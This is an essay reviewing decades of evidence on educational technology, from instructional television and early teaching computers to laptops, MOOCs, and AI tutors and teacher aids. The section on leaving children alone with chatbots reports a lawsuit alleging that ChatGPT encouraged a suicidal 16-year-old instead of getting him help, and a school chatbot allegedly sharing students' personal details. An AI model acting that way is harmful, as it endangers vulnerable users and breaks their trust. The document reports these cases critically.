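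Nobody had tested the children before the broadcasts began, so Johnson's claim had no sound basis. Schramm, whose early reports had helped persuade Johnson that the project was working, later pieced together the available scores with two colleagues. In 1981 they concluded that the scores showed neither success nor failure, only that television "did not accomplish the expected miracle". Even a clear improvement would have been hard to credit to television, because school spending had risen from $50 per pupil in 1961 to $1,041 in 1980.

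Older students liked television least. In a 1972 survey, 70.6% of fifth graders said they learned better with it, compared with 23.5% of twelfth graders. The next year, officials let teachers decide whether to use the broadcasts. High schools had stopped using them by 1975, and by 1979 the studio that had once made 6,000 programmes a year was producing a single series.

Watters sees this as a rejection of central control, haste and too much television, but not of television itself. That seems right, at least for the younger grades. Faleali'i (1976), in *A Study Of The Attitudes Of Public School Teachers Toward Instructional Television*, recommended that the education department continue to encourage television in elementary schools. Jamison and colleagues found some evidence that television worked relatively better with younger children in other places too.

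Samoa fits Cuban's cycle only in part. The promises were extravagant, but television was heavily used for years, with children spending about a third of the school day in front of the screen. However, teachers had no choice about using it, and use collapsed once they had one.

### El Salvador

El Salvador introduced a similar system in February 1969, with American support, for grades 7 to 9. Only about a fifth of its teachers had training suited to the level they taught. A "teleteacher" gave a 20-minute lesson in mathematics, science, Spanish, English or social studies, and the class teacher then explained difficult points and answered questions. The trial began with 32 classes and about a thousand students. By 1972 most students in public middle schools within reach of the signal were learning this way.

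The American aid agency hired a Stanford team led by Schramm to evaluate the project. The researchers compared students with and without television. Test scores rose, and *Instructional television in the educational reform of El Salvador*, a report on the pilot, describes more equal learning gains and mostly favourable attitudes among students and teachers. But the government had also rewritten the curriculum, retrained teachers and issued new workbooks, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from television. Schramm was also the leading advocate of educational television in poor countries, which is a reason to treat the favourable findings with some caution.

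Television was expensive, and the cost per student would fall only if enrolment grew much faster than the number of teachers. The government abolished fees in grades 7 to 9, and enrolment rose by 35%. Schools then divided the day into morning and afternoon sessions, and teachers taught the same lessons twice to different students for little extra pay. Part of the saving that planners expected from television therefore depended on this extra work. But the running cost per student rose by at least 13%, even without counting the equipment.

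Teachers were fairly open to television at first, but many came to resent it. Rural teachers felt that the well-dressed teleteacher exposed their weaknesses to their pupils, and union leaders feared that the government would train fewer teachers. The union held a national strike over benefits in 1968 and another in 1971. The televised lessons continued during the second strike, which made teachers feel that the government thought it could do without them. Police and paramilitaries attacked and killed supporters of the strikes, and many teachers later joined the militant opposition.

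The ministry gradually gave up on television in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as the country slid into civil war. Poor maintenance had already put half the sets out of action in some schools. The reform was a partial success, because more children stayed in school and their scores went up, but television did not make teaching cheaper or teachers less necessary. Mexico's television schools date from the same period and still operate, so the collapse does not show that televised schooling could not last.

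### Suppes and the first teaching computers

Unlike television, computers could choose a student's next exercise based on the student's last answers. The philosopher Patrick Suppes ran a computer-teaching laboratory at Stanford. His 1966 paper *The Uses of Computers in Education* predicted that within a few years millions of children would have "a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle", who had taught Alexander the Great.

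The rest of the article is more cautious. Suppes described drill programs, which gave children practice in what a teacher had already taught them, and tutorial programs, which introduced new material and called a teacher over when a child was stuck. A tutor like Aristotle would need a third kind, a dialogue program that could answer a student's own questions. Only elementary prototypes existed, because it was hard for a computer to work out what a student was asking. Language models can now do this, so optimists can reasonably say that Suppes correctly predicted what computers would do but expected it too soon.

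The drill programs reached the most children. Pupils took daily turns of five to ten minutes at a teletype, a typewriter connected by telephone line to the computer at Stanford. The computer usually set 20 exercises at one of five levels of difficulty. If a child answered wrongly or took longer than about ten seconds, the computer repeated the question. After a second failure it printed the answer and gave the child one more try. Children who got more than 80% right moved up a level the next day, and those who got fewer than 60% right moved down. Suppes said these thresholds came from "practical and pedagogical intuition".

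Children in McComb, Mississippi, used the arithmetic drill in 1967–68. The table shows the average gains that they and comparison classes made on a standardised arithmetic test over the year. A gain of 1 equals a year of typical progress.

| Grade | With computer drill | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1.72 | 1.13 |

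These differences are large, although the unit has the same weaknesses as "months of learning". A comparison in California shows why they may overstate the computer's benefit. Fifth graders who used the drill there gained 0.7 of a year, while those in a comparison school, where staff had added 25 minutes of arithmetic a day, gained 1.7. A determined school could therefore do better than the computer, but it took more time and more work from teachers. The result also suggests that some of the computer's advantage in Mississippi came from additional practice.

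A study of 312 deaf pupils provided better evidence. Researchers randomly assigned the number of drill sessions each pupil would get over five months, and every ten sessions added about 0.08 of a year to the pupil's score. The most intensively drilled group averaged 76 sessions, which implies a gain of roughly 0.6 of a year.

A project in New York was less successful. Children received five-minute telephone calls at home for spoken arithmetic, no more than three days a week in most grades. The project made no significant difference overall, and some of the children did not really take part.

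Suppes co-wrote the survey that reports these results, so he was partly reviewing his own work. But other researchers reviewed more than 30 experiments with about 10,000 children and also found strong evidence that drill raised scores when schools added it to ordinary lessons. None of this shows that computers could make up for missing teachers. Jamison and colleagues knew of no school that had brought in computers and changed the number of students per teacher.

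Tutorial programs came closer to doing a teacher's job. In 1966 more than 100 first graders at Brentwood School, in a poor district near Stanford, started learning reading or mathematics from a computer. Time quoted Suppes calling computers "the only serious hope" for teaching that suited each child. The children who learned reading this way later did better on vocabulary and pronunciation than classmates who learned mathematics, but no better on reading comprehension. Both groups used a computer, so its novelty cannot explain the difference.

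Some university courses moved all their class time onto the computer, including the five weekly hours of a first-year Russian course at Stanford. Of the 30 students who enrolled in that course, 73% finished the year, compared with 32% of the 38 in ordinary classes. The computer students also made fewer mistakes in the final examinations. Both groups were small and came from a selective university.

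The largest test of the period took place in American community colleges, which admit a much wider range of students. The National Science Foundation supported trials of two systems there. PLATO, from the University of Illinois, connected many terminals to a large central computer. In an earlier nursing course on PLATO, all 38 students had finished in 50 hours or less what took 84 hours in lectures. TICCIT used cheaper minicomputers with television sets as screens. Its students could choose how to work through the material but were expected to master each part.

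The Educational Testing Service, which designs many American examinations, evaluated both systems. *Evaluation of the Plato IV Computer-Based Education System in the Community College* (Appel and Murphy, 1977) found that PLATO was popular but had no consistent effect on achievement. *Evaluation of the TICCIT Computer-Assisted Instructional System in the Community College* (Alderman, 1978) found that TICCIT students who finished their courses tended to do better than students in ordinary classes, but that fewer TICCIT students finished within the term.

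Completion remained a concern for TICCIT's users. *An exploratory study of the relationship between learner control patterns* (1982) followed 148 community-college students in algebra and English to see whether those who finished within the eleven-week term had worked through the lessons differently from the rest. A student working alone at a terminal can drift for weeks without regular class meetings to set the pace and show when they are falling behind. Low completion also makes the good scores harder to trust, because the students who struggled most may have left before the final test.

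## The record from school computers to personalised learning software

Cheap microcomputers reached schools around 1980. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted children to program computers rather than be taught by them, as Suppes had wanted. In *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert argued that children could pick up mathematics much as children in France pick up French, by writing programs in Logo, a simple language that moves a "turtle" around the screen. Researchers at Bank Street College in New York tested part of this idea a few years later and found that pupils who had programmed in Logo for a year did no better on a planning task than pupils who had not.

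Schools went on buying computers, mostly for practice exercises and word processing. In Israel, the national lottery paid for computers in many schools in the mid-1990s. The economists Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy found that teachers used the computers, but that pupils' scores did not rise and may have fallen in fourth-grade mathematics.

### The American trial of reading and mathematics software

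The US Congress ordered a larger test in the No Child Left Behind Act, the school-reform law of 2002. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reported the first year's results. Companies had submitted 160 products, and the Department of Education chose 16. All 16 had some earlier evidence in their favour, and 12 had won awards or nominations. The department knew that this selection made the study more likely to find an effect, but it did not want to spend money testing unpromising software.

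The researchers recruited 132 schools, mostly in poor districts. Within each school they randomly assigned volunteer teachers, 439 in all, either to use a product or to teach as usual. Students took standardised tests in autumn and spring.

| Group | Students | Recorded hours of use per student | Average yearly licence fee | Score with software | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 1 | 2,619 | Almost 30 | $100 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
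| Reading, grade 4 | 2,265 | 7 or 20, depending on product | $96 | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics, grade 6 | 3,136 | 17 | $18 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra | 1,404 | 15 | $15 | 37.3% | 38.1% |

Algebra scores are percentages of correct answers, and the other scores use a scale from 1 to 99 on which the national average is 50. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest, in sixth-grade mathematics, was about 0.07 standard deviations.

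Students used the software for only about a tenth of their lesson time in the subject. Teachers could drop a product they disliked, and vendors were responsible for encouraging them to use it. The trial therefore shows what a school could expect if it bought the software, but it is weaker evidence of what a child might learn from using it every day.

In a second report under the same title, Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) examined whether more practice helped by following 115 of the teachers into another year with new students. The software's effect improved in algebra, worsened in sixth-grade mathematics and did not change significantly in reading. Among these teachers' first graders, average use fell from about 43 hours to 20, although nearly all the teachers in the first year had said they would use the products again.

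The second report also gave separate results for ten products. Only LeapTrack, a supplement for fourth-grade reading, had a significant effect, of about 0.09 SD. This is weak evidence, because if none of the ten products worked, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

### One Laptop per Child

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, announced One Laptop per Child, which revived Papert's ideas on a far larger scale. *One Laptop Per Child*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the original promise of a $100 computer with which poor children could teach themselves and each other. Negroponte forecast that 100 to 150 million laptops would reach developing countries by 2008. By August 2010 the project had delivered or taken orders for about 1.5 million, at roughly $188 each, as Warschauer and Ames report in *Can One Laptop per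 Child Save the World's Poor?* (2010).

Negroponte hoped the laptop would make up for bad or missing teachers. He said that a teacher in a poor rural school might have only a sixth-grade education, and that in some countries as many as a third of teachers never came to work. Critics doubted that anyone could hand a child a laptop and leave. Negroponte replied, "You actually can," at a conference covered in GOOD's *Go Ahead, Give a Kid a Laptop and Walk Away* (2010). There he also claimed that half the Peruvian children with laptops were teaching their parents to read and write.

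Peru was the biggest customer, with about 900,000 laptops, and it allowed researchers to test them. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and 39 programs, including a word processor, puzzles and tools for making music. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) compared 318 rural primary schools, some of which had been chosen at random to receive laptops. After 15 months, the schools in the programme had more than one computer per pupil. Their pupils used computers much more in class and at home, but scored no better in mathematics and language.

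*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether schools had needed more time by following another 531 randomly assigned schools and their pupils for ten years. It found no significant effect on test scores, on completing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), a summary by the researchers, the estimates for second graders are precise enough to rule out gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by about one percentage point, which may mean that the laptops did slight harm.

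Children got much better at using the laptop itself, by 0.4 SD, but did no better on tests of reasoning or verbal fluency. Their teachers were more likely to have had training, but had no better digital skills than other teachers and used the laptops only a little more in class. Morgan Ames, who studied the project in the field, says in Henry Jenkins' *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019) that almost none of the children cared about its educational software, and that those who used their laptops at all followed their own interests.

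### Online courses

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, offer video lectures and computer-marked exercises to anyone who registers. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun put a Stanford course on artificial intelligence online in 2011, and 160,000 people signed up. He founded a company, Udacity, and, according to the National Association of Scholars, told Wired that only ten universities might be left in fifty years.

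In January 2013 Udacity and San José State University in California began offering three low-cost mathematics courses for credit. Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013), in *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, compared the share of students who passed with results from ordinary classes on campus:

| Course | Campus classes | Udacity, university's own students | Udacity, other students |
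|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial mathematics | 34–54% (students repeating the course, 2004–2009) | 30% | 16% |
| College algebra | 76% (spring 2013) | 50% | 17% |
| Elementary statistics | 75% (spring 2013) | 54% | 47% |

The comparison puts Udacity at a disadvantage, because the project deliberately recruited students who were likely to struggle. All the university's own students in the remedial course had failed it before, and many of the students from outside the university came from a high school in a poor area. Only about 200 students finished the three courses. But struggling students were also the ones cheap online teaching was supposed to help.

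The university suspended the courses that July, after the spring session. Summer results then looked far better. The Los Angeles Times' *Pass rates up for online classes at San Jose State* (2013) reported pass rates of 83% in statistics and 73% in algebra. But Udacity had by then opened the courses to everyone, and 53% of the summer students already had a college degree or other college qualification, according to Thrun's own figures on the blog e-Literate. The dropout rate also rose, from 17% in spring to 40% in summer, according to Campus Technology's *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (2013). If the summer pass rates exclude students who withdrew, as the spring rates did, that alone would raise them.

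Within months Thrun said "we have a lousy product", in an interview that Downes quotes. Udacity turned to corporate training, Cavanagh (2013) reports.

Completion rates in other MOOCs are only slightly better than the usual headline figure. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined 12.67 million registrations for Harvard and MIT courses. About half of registrants never opened the course. Of those who did, 5% finished in 2013–14 and 3% in 2017–18.

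These percentages include people who never planned to finish, because registering is often the only way to see what a course contains. In *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent*, Reich (2014) used a survey of students in nine Harvard courses. On average, 22% of those who intended to earn a certificate earned one, compared with 6% of those who meant only to browse. In the larger set of courses, 12% to 18% of students who intended to finish did so, depending on the year, as did about half of those who had paid. By late 2018 all the main MOOC companies had begun helping universities run online master's degrees, some costing more than $20,000.

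### Knewton, AltSchool and Summit

The companies that sold "personalised learning" in the 2010s promised software that would adapt to each child. Knewton, founded in 2008, used a student's earlier answers to choose the next exercise. Its founder, Jose Ferreira, called it a "robot tutor in the sky" in a 2015 radio interview and said it could "semi-read your mind". Large publishers built Knewton into their products, but Pearson, the most important of them, later dropped it. Another publisher, Wiley, bought what was left of the company in 2019, after investors had put in more than $150 million.

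AltSchool resembled today's Alpha School. Max Ventilla, a former Google executive, opened small private schools in San Francisco and New York where children worked through individual "playlists" of tasks. AltSchool planned to test its software in these schools and then sell it to others. Mark Zuckerberg and other investors supplied over $170 million. AltSchool started closing schools in 2017, and two years later it handed the remaining ones to another operator and changed its name.

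Summit Learning spread much further, reaching nearly 400 schools by 2018–19. Summit, a network of charter schools, built the platform with engineers from Facebook and gave it to schools for free. Students learned facts and skills online at their own pace, worked on projects in class and met a teacher each week for mentoring. Some students in Brooklyn walked out in protest, and families in Kansas complained about how long their children spent at screens. Summit had told schools that research supported its approach, but it had turned down a proposal from Harvard researchers to measure the platform's effects, and nobody can say whether its students learned more or less than they would have otherwise. A new non-profit took over the program in 2019.

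### Why the results fell short

Birmingham, Alabama, is the clearest example of buying hardware without a plan for teaching with it. The mayor wanted to give children Negroponte's laptops and "get out of their way". After a trial of less than six weeks in one school, the city handed laptops to pupils in the first five grades. Most classrooms had no internet, and teachers got two hours of paid training. Warschauer and Ames report that within twenty months many of the laptops were broken and schools hardly used the rest. A charity in Paraguay did much better at getting teachers to use the same machine, but it employed 15 full-time trainers for ten schools, and a country short of skilled adults would have trouble finding enough trainers to do the same.

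Many students and teachers make little use of technology when it is optional. Among the San José students, 10% of those who handed in fewer problem sets than the median passed, compared with 56% of the rest. The number of problem sets handed in was the best predictor of success, ahead of students' backgrounds or the course they took. This does not prove that more students would have passed if they had done more problems, since some probably gave up because they didn't understand the material.

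MOOCs are the usual example of gains going to people who are already well off. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente say that nearly all the growth came from the richest countries, but in their own table those countries account for about 62% of the growth in enrolments up to the peak year. Certificate rates are stronger evidence. In 2012–13, 6.3% of enrolments from the least developed countries led to a certificate, against 5.2% from the most developed. By 2017–18 the rates were 0.5% and 1.5%. Certificates cost money by then, which may explain part of the reversal.

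Negroponte rejected pilot projects on principle. He compared laptops to electricity, which nobody would test on a control group before supplying it. The first model shipped with a keyboard so thin that keys came off in normal use, and a third of the technical problems reported in Uruguay involved replacing it. A one-term trial in a few schools would probably have exposed this fault and shown how little teachers used the laptops.

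### Reich's version of the argument

In *Failure to Disrupt* (2020), Justin Reich, the MIT researcher behind the MOOC studies, makes the sceptics' case more carefully than most. Reich thinks that educational technology works in places, particularly in subjects such as early mathematics where a computer can easily check the answers, but that it does not transform schools. Teachers struggle with unfamiliar tools and readily adopt familiar-looking ones, such as digital flashcards, which change little. Richer students get more even out of free software, because they have more time, help and confidence. Computers can mark only routine work, which is what people have least need to learn. Developers improve software by collecting data about children and experimenting on them, which many parents dislike.

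Schools absorb new technology into what they already do. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente describe such technology as "domesticated by existing cultures and systems", and three years before ChatGPT they named artificial intelligence as a likely next case.

The point about marking applies least to AI tutors, because a language model can comment on an essay or a page of mathematical working, although trials are needed to show how well. The other points would apply even to an excellent AI tutor. Even if such a tutor were free, a child with a quiet room and a parent nearby would probably still get more from it than a child without them.

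### Whether the machine itself matters

Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, argued in 1983 that no medium causes learning. He compared media to a truck that delivers groceries but does not improve anyone's diet. When students learn more from a computer course than from a teacher, the course usually has different content, a better method or more work put into it. The advantage tends to shrink when the same person prepares both versions. Clark later proposed testing whether another medium could produce the same learning. If it could, the cause must be something the two media share, namely the teaching method.

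Robert Kozma, another researcher on educational media, replied that medium and method are not so easy to separate. One of his examples was ThinkerTools, a computer simulation in which children push a dot around the screen and see how forces change its motion. A textbook can only describe this. Clark answered that another medium could always provide whatever caused the learning.

The American software trial fits Clark's view. Most of the products gave tutorials, exercises and tests, much as a textbook and worksheets would. Observers saw less lecturing and more individual practice in classes that used them, but scores hardly differed. One Laptop per Child also fits his view. Kozma praised the laptop's "truly novel features", such as its wireless network and off-grid power, in *One Laptop Per Child and Education Reform*. These features helped with conditions in poor schools, but they did not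 explain the lessons to students.

Clark's argument supports sceptics less than it seems to, because he accepted that the choice of medium affects cost and access, which are what matter to a country without enough teachers. In a village with no shop, a delivery truck makes a great difference to what people eat. Similarly, a conversation that responds to a child's own mistake may teach equally well whether it comes from a person or a program, but where no person is available, it matters a lot whether a program can provide it.

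### Did sceptics choose the failures?

Historians of school technology tend to write about the devices introduced with the grandest promises, which were the most likely to disappoint. Less famous projects often did better. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Peruvian study, cites more than a dozen evaluations of specific learning programs. These programs generally had better results than laptops alone, especially when children used them in extra time after school. The paper also cites a study of internet access in Peruvian schools that found gains of only 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year but 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. That study was not randomised, but it is a reason not to write off technology after one year.

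At about the time of the Udacity courses, San José State added online material from edX, a non-profit MOOC provider, to an engineering course that still met on campus. The pass rate rose to 91%, from as low as 55%, according to College Insurrection's *Online Education Inceases Pass Rates at California School* (2013). The figures come from the university, which did not assign students at random, so other changes may explain some of the rise.

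A fair test would also compare technology with other attempts to improve schools. The average effect in the 141 large trials that Kraft cites was only 0.06 SD, and most of those programmes did not involve computers. If most school reforms achieve little, the disappointing results of classroom technology are weak evidence that it works worse than other reforms.

Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on how much was promised. A gain of 0.09 SD, like LeapTrack's, is medium-sized by Kraft's standards but tiny beside Bloom's 2 SD. Harvard and MIT alone had more than 30,000 MOOC completions in 2017–18, which would be a respectable number for free courses if nobody had predicted the end of universities. The American trial was too small to measure single products precisely. Its estimate for one first-grade program, Destination Reading, was again 0.09 SD, but the true effect could plausibly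 have been anywhere from −0.07 to 0.26, so "no significant effect" here could mean anything from slight harm to a large benefit.

That excuse does not apply to One Laptop per Child. In Peru, where the laptops cost the government about $200 a child, the researchers could rule out even small gains after ten years. The record as a whole gives good reason to doubt that AI tutors will live up to Khan's or Gates's forecasts, but much weaker reason to expect no benefit at all.

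### What a better machine would change

A language-model tutor can respond to a student's reasoning, which neither the laptops in Peru nor Knewton's software could do. But it usually needs electricity and an internet connection. Some Peruvian schools had no electricity, others had a single socket in the principal's office, and most had no internet.

The Udacity courses provide limited evidence about on-demand help, which students could get online from people. By the fifth week, 127 of the 213 students in the study had not contacted the support staff. A quarter of them passed, compared with 45% of those who had. After accounting for effort and other differences, the researchers found no positive link between using the service and passing. They warn against concluding that support is useless, since many students did not know it existed and others found the website difficult. An AI tutor built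 into each exercise would at least be easier to find, but it would still need to engage students who were not doing the exercises.

Better software does not make buyers more likely to test it first, and it may be harder to test. The American trial took more than three years from choosing the products to publishing its first results. An AI company may replace its model several times in that period, and a school would then be buying a version that nobody had tested.

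## The case for AI as an aid to teachers

Some people expect AI to do a lot of good in schools, but only by helping the adults who work there. They point out that much of teaching is not explanation. In one morning a primary teacher might break up a quarrel, notice that a talkative girl has gone quiet, drop an exercise because half the class is lost, and talk a bored boy into trying one more problem. A chatbot can explain fractions, but somebody still has to supervise the children, keep them working and judge what they need. On this view, a country with too few teachers should use AI to make each of them more effective and keep recruiting more.

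In its 2023 monitoring report, *Technology in education: a tool on whose terms?*, UNESCO called on governments to make sure that technology never replaces in-person teaching led by a teacher.

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, attributes the success of tutoring to frequent sessions, good teaching, attention to each student's results and a relationship that keeps students coming back. It suggests judging any AI tutor by which of these conditions it reproduces, changes or drops. It concludes that current research supports using AI to make human tutors better, and that AI-led tutoring is promising only as extra practice. Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because SCALE defines "high-impact tutoring" as live teaching led by a person. An AI tutor could not qualify however much its students learned.

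### Schooling without a teacher in the room

In 2020 most of the world's schools closed, and lessons moved to video calls, worksheets, television and radio. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell combined 42 studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning* (2023). They estimated that students were 0.14 SD behind where they would otherwise have been, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.17. The University of Oxford's *More than one third of year's learning lost in pandemic* gives the loss as about 35% of a school year. That unit has the same faults as "months of learning". The gap opened early in the pandemic and persisted. It was wider among poorer children and in mathematics than among richer children and in reading.

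*The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (Di Pietro, 2023) used a more balanced mix of countries and estimated the loss at 0.19 SD. Students lose about as much after a major natural disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, which suggests that upheaval alone can do this much damage. Children in 2020 also had frightened parents, lost family income and no contact with friends, and *The Impact of School Closures on Learning and Mental Health of Children* (Mazrekaj and De Witte, 2023) found that their mental health got worse. Many of them still had a teacher by video call. The pandemic therefore shows that emergency remote schooling was worse than ordinary schooling, but not how much of the difference came from the teacher's absence.

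Full-time online charter schools in the United States offer a comparison from normal times, with families who chose online schooling. In 2015 CREDO, a research centre at Stanford, matched their students with students in ordinary schools who had similar earlier scores and backgrounds. Over a year, the online students gained 0.25 SD less in mathematics and 0.10 SD less in reading. CREDO translated the mathematics gap into 180 days of learning, a full American school year, which would be literally true only if the online students learned no mathematics that year.

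Matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups. Some families choose online schools because a child is ill, bullied or already failing, and that child might have fallen behind in any school. But a companion study by the research firm Mathematica found that online students typically got less live teaching in a week than students in ordinary schools got in a day, and that online school principals named keeping students engaged as their greatest problem. These findings may help explain why the online schools did badly, and they fit the view that children need an adult to keep them working.

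Teachers also affect things that tests do not measure. *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), by the economist Kirabo Jackson, found that some teachers of ninth graders in North Carolina improved their students' attendance, behaviour and grades, and that these were often not the teachers who raised test scores most. A teacher's effect on behaviour also predicted whether students would finish high school better than the teacher's effect on test scores did. A trial that measures only test scores could therefore miss much of what students lose when software takes over a class. But Jackson compared teachers with one another, not with software, and his results also imply that some teachers made attendance and behaviour worse than their colleagues would have.

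None of these students had a language-model tutor, and all three comparisons were with a functioning school. The evidence therefore gives governments a strong reason to be wary of replacing teachers they already have, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do about a vacant post.

### The hazards of leaving a child alone with a chatbot

Safety is a separate reason to keep adults involved, because chatbots make mistakes that children are poorly equipped to notice. When the Wall Street Journal tested Khanmigo in early 2024, the chatbot got subtractions as simple as 343 − 17 wrong. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but a child who has to ask how to add fractions still cannot tell when the explanation is wrong.

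In a British trial of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, human tutors read each of the model's messages before a student could see it. They approved 76.4% with little or no editing, according to the SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. Some of the other messages may have been correct but too hard for the student. Without supervision, students would have received all of them as the model wrote them.

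A pupil's conversation with a chatbot can also move far from schoolwork. In August 2025 a Californian couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about wanting to die, and the chatbot encouraged him instead of getting him help. OpenAI denies responsibility but has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. One teacher could not read all the conversations of sixty pupils, so a school would need software to alert an adult to the worrying ones.

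The best-known privacy case comes from Los Angeles, where the school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. Within about three months, AllHere, the company that built it, had furloughed most of its staff for lack of money. A former senior engineer then told the education news site The 74 that the chatbot had included students' personal details in requests that did not need them and shared them with other companies. Even careful systems can leak personal information, because software that automatically removes names may miss a telephone number or a story that identifies a child's family.

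A teacher in the room would not have prevented most of this. The boy in California talked to ChatGPT outside school, and the alleged fault in Los Angeles was in how the company handled data. These cases support limits on what an AI tutor will discuss with a child, alerts to a responsible adult, and strict data rules at least as much as they support having a teacher present.

### Tutor CoPilot

Tutor CoPilot, a system developed at Stanford, avoids some of these dangers because children never use it. It helps human tutors who teach mathematics by text chat. Many of them are inexperienced and respond to a mistake with a stock phrase such as "Please try again". The system works as follows:

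1. A student makes a mistake, and the tutor clicks a button.
2. The system removes names from the conversation and sends a limited number of recent messages to a language model.
3. The model follows instructions based on recordings of experienced teachers, who had thought aloud about how they would respond to students' mistakes.
4. The tutor sees three suggested replies and can send one, edit it, ask for a new one or choose from seven other teaching strategies.

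If a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the AI might suggest that the human tutor ask where the 5 came from. The tutor can ignore the suggestion if the student obviously made a typo.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-week trial of the system in spring 2024 with 783 tutors and 1,013 students. The students, all below grade level, were in grades 3 to 6 at nine schools in a southern American district. The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the tool. Each session ended with a short quiz on the day's topic, which students had to pass before going on to the next topic.

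| Tutors | Students who passed, without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

Lower-rated tutors with the tool did at least as well as higher-rated tutors without it. In an analysis of about 240,000 of the tutors' messages, those with the tool were about 10% more likely to have students explain their thinking and used less empty praise, which may help explain the result. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, whereas coaching a teacher costs at least $4,800 by one American estimate.

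These are the effects of giving tutors access to the tool, whether or not they used it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, which implies that tutors used it in only about three sessions in ten.

The end-of-session quiz is a narrow measure because it stays close to what the tutor has just taught. The researchers had planned to use a standardised mathematics test at the end of the year, but the platform kept matching students with different tutors, so most students had sessions both with and without the tool. They found no significant gain on the standardised test. They roughly project a gain of 0.024 SD from a full year with the tool, which is small even by Kraft's thresholds. At $20 a tutor, the tool might still be worth buying, but it would not bring weak students up to grade level.

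### Sharing students between a tutor and a computer

Software can also help a limited number of adults teach more students by keeping some students busy while the tutor works with others. Saga Education, an American charity, used to give ninth and tenth graders a daily 50-minute mathematics session with one tutor for every two students, at about $3,500 per student per year. It then tried groups of four ninth graders. Two worked with the tutor while the other two used ALEKS, a program that picks problems to suit what each student knows, and the next day they swapped. Each tutor could teach about 24 students instead of 12, and the cost per student fell by about 30%.

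Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?*, tested this arrangement by randomly assigning about 4,000 students in Chicago and New York to either the programme or their normal timetable. Assignment to the programme raised standardised mathematics scores by 0.19 SD, and the effect on students who took part was 0.23 SD. By Kraft's standards, the first effect is just short of large and the second is large. The second is also almost as large as the effect of the more expensive version. The pandemic cancelled the second year's tests, so the test scores cover only the first year, but grades halfway through the second year improved by about as much as they had in the first.

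The trial cannot show how much the software contributed. The programme usually replaced an elective subject or a study period, so its students got much more mathematics than the comparison group. No group of students saw a tutor on alternate days without using ALEKS on the other days. If students learned nothing on the computer days, a school could let them keep their elective on those days and get the same result.

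Bhatt and colleagues suspect that a tutor's company keeps students motivated, and that each additional hour alone with software therefore helps them less. That is plausible, but the tutors had no detectable effect on attendance or suspensions, so any benefit from the relationship appeared in students' mathematics rather than in their behaviour at school.

A later trial included similar programmes in ordinary school districts. In 2023–24, districts in several American states offered either standard tutoring, usually with four students per tutor, or a cheaper version. Bhatt, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report*, analysed results for 16,435 students:

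| | Standard tutoring | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per student | About $2,000 | About $1,200 |
| Average time with the programme, for students who took part | 17 hours | 13 hours |
| Effect on students who took part | 0.055 SD | 0.085 SD |

The cheaper version usually had up to eight students per tutor, with software to help. But one site used groups of eight without software, and another used software without a tutor. The averages also come from partly different sets of schools. The results are good evidence that districts can save money without losing the benefit, but they do not show that adding software makes tutoring better.

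The effects were much smaller than Saga's, mainly because students got little tutoring. The gain per minute of tutoring was about the same, but students in the Saga trials had received between 34 and 82 hours a year. Schools told the researchers that too many other things competed for time in the school day, and software does not create more time for tutoring, though it can reduce the number of tutors a school needs.

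### Saving teachers' time

More teachers might also stay in the job if AI lightened their workload. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, tested whether ChatGPT saved time for 259 science teachers in England. They randomly assigned 68 schools to two groups. In half of the schools, teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds prepared lessons using ChatGPT and an online guide. Teachers in the other schools agreed not to use generative AI for these lessons.

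In the last five weeks of a ten-week trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, while the others spent 81.5, a difference of about 25 minutes, or 31%. The teachers timed themselves in online diaries. The ChatGPT group saved this time even though they used the tool for only about a third of the lessons, mostly to write quizzes or find ideas for activities. According to NFER, the research foundation that ran the trial, they used ChatGPT 3.5, which was the free version at the time and is very weak by today's standards.

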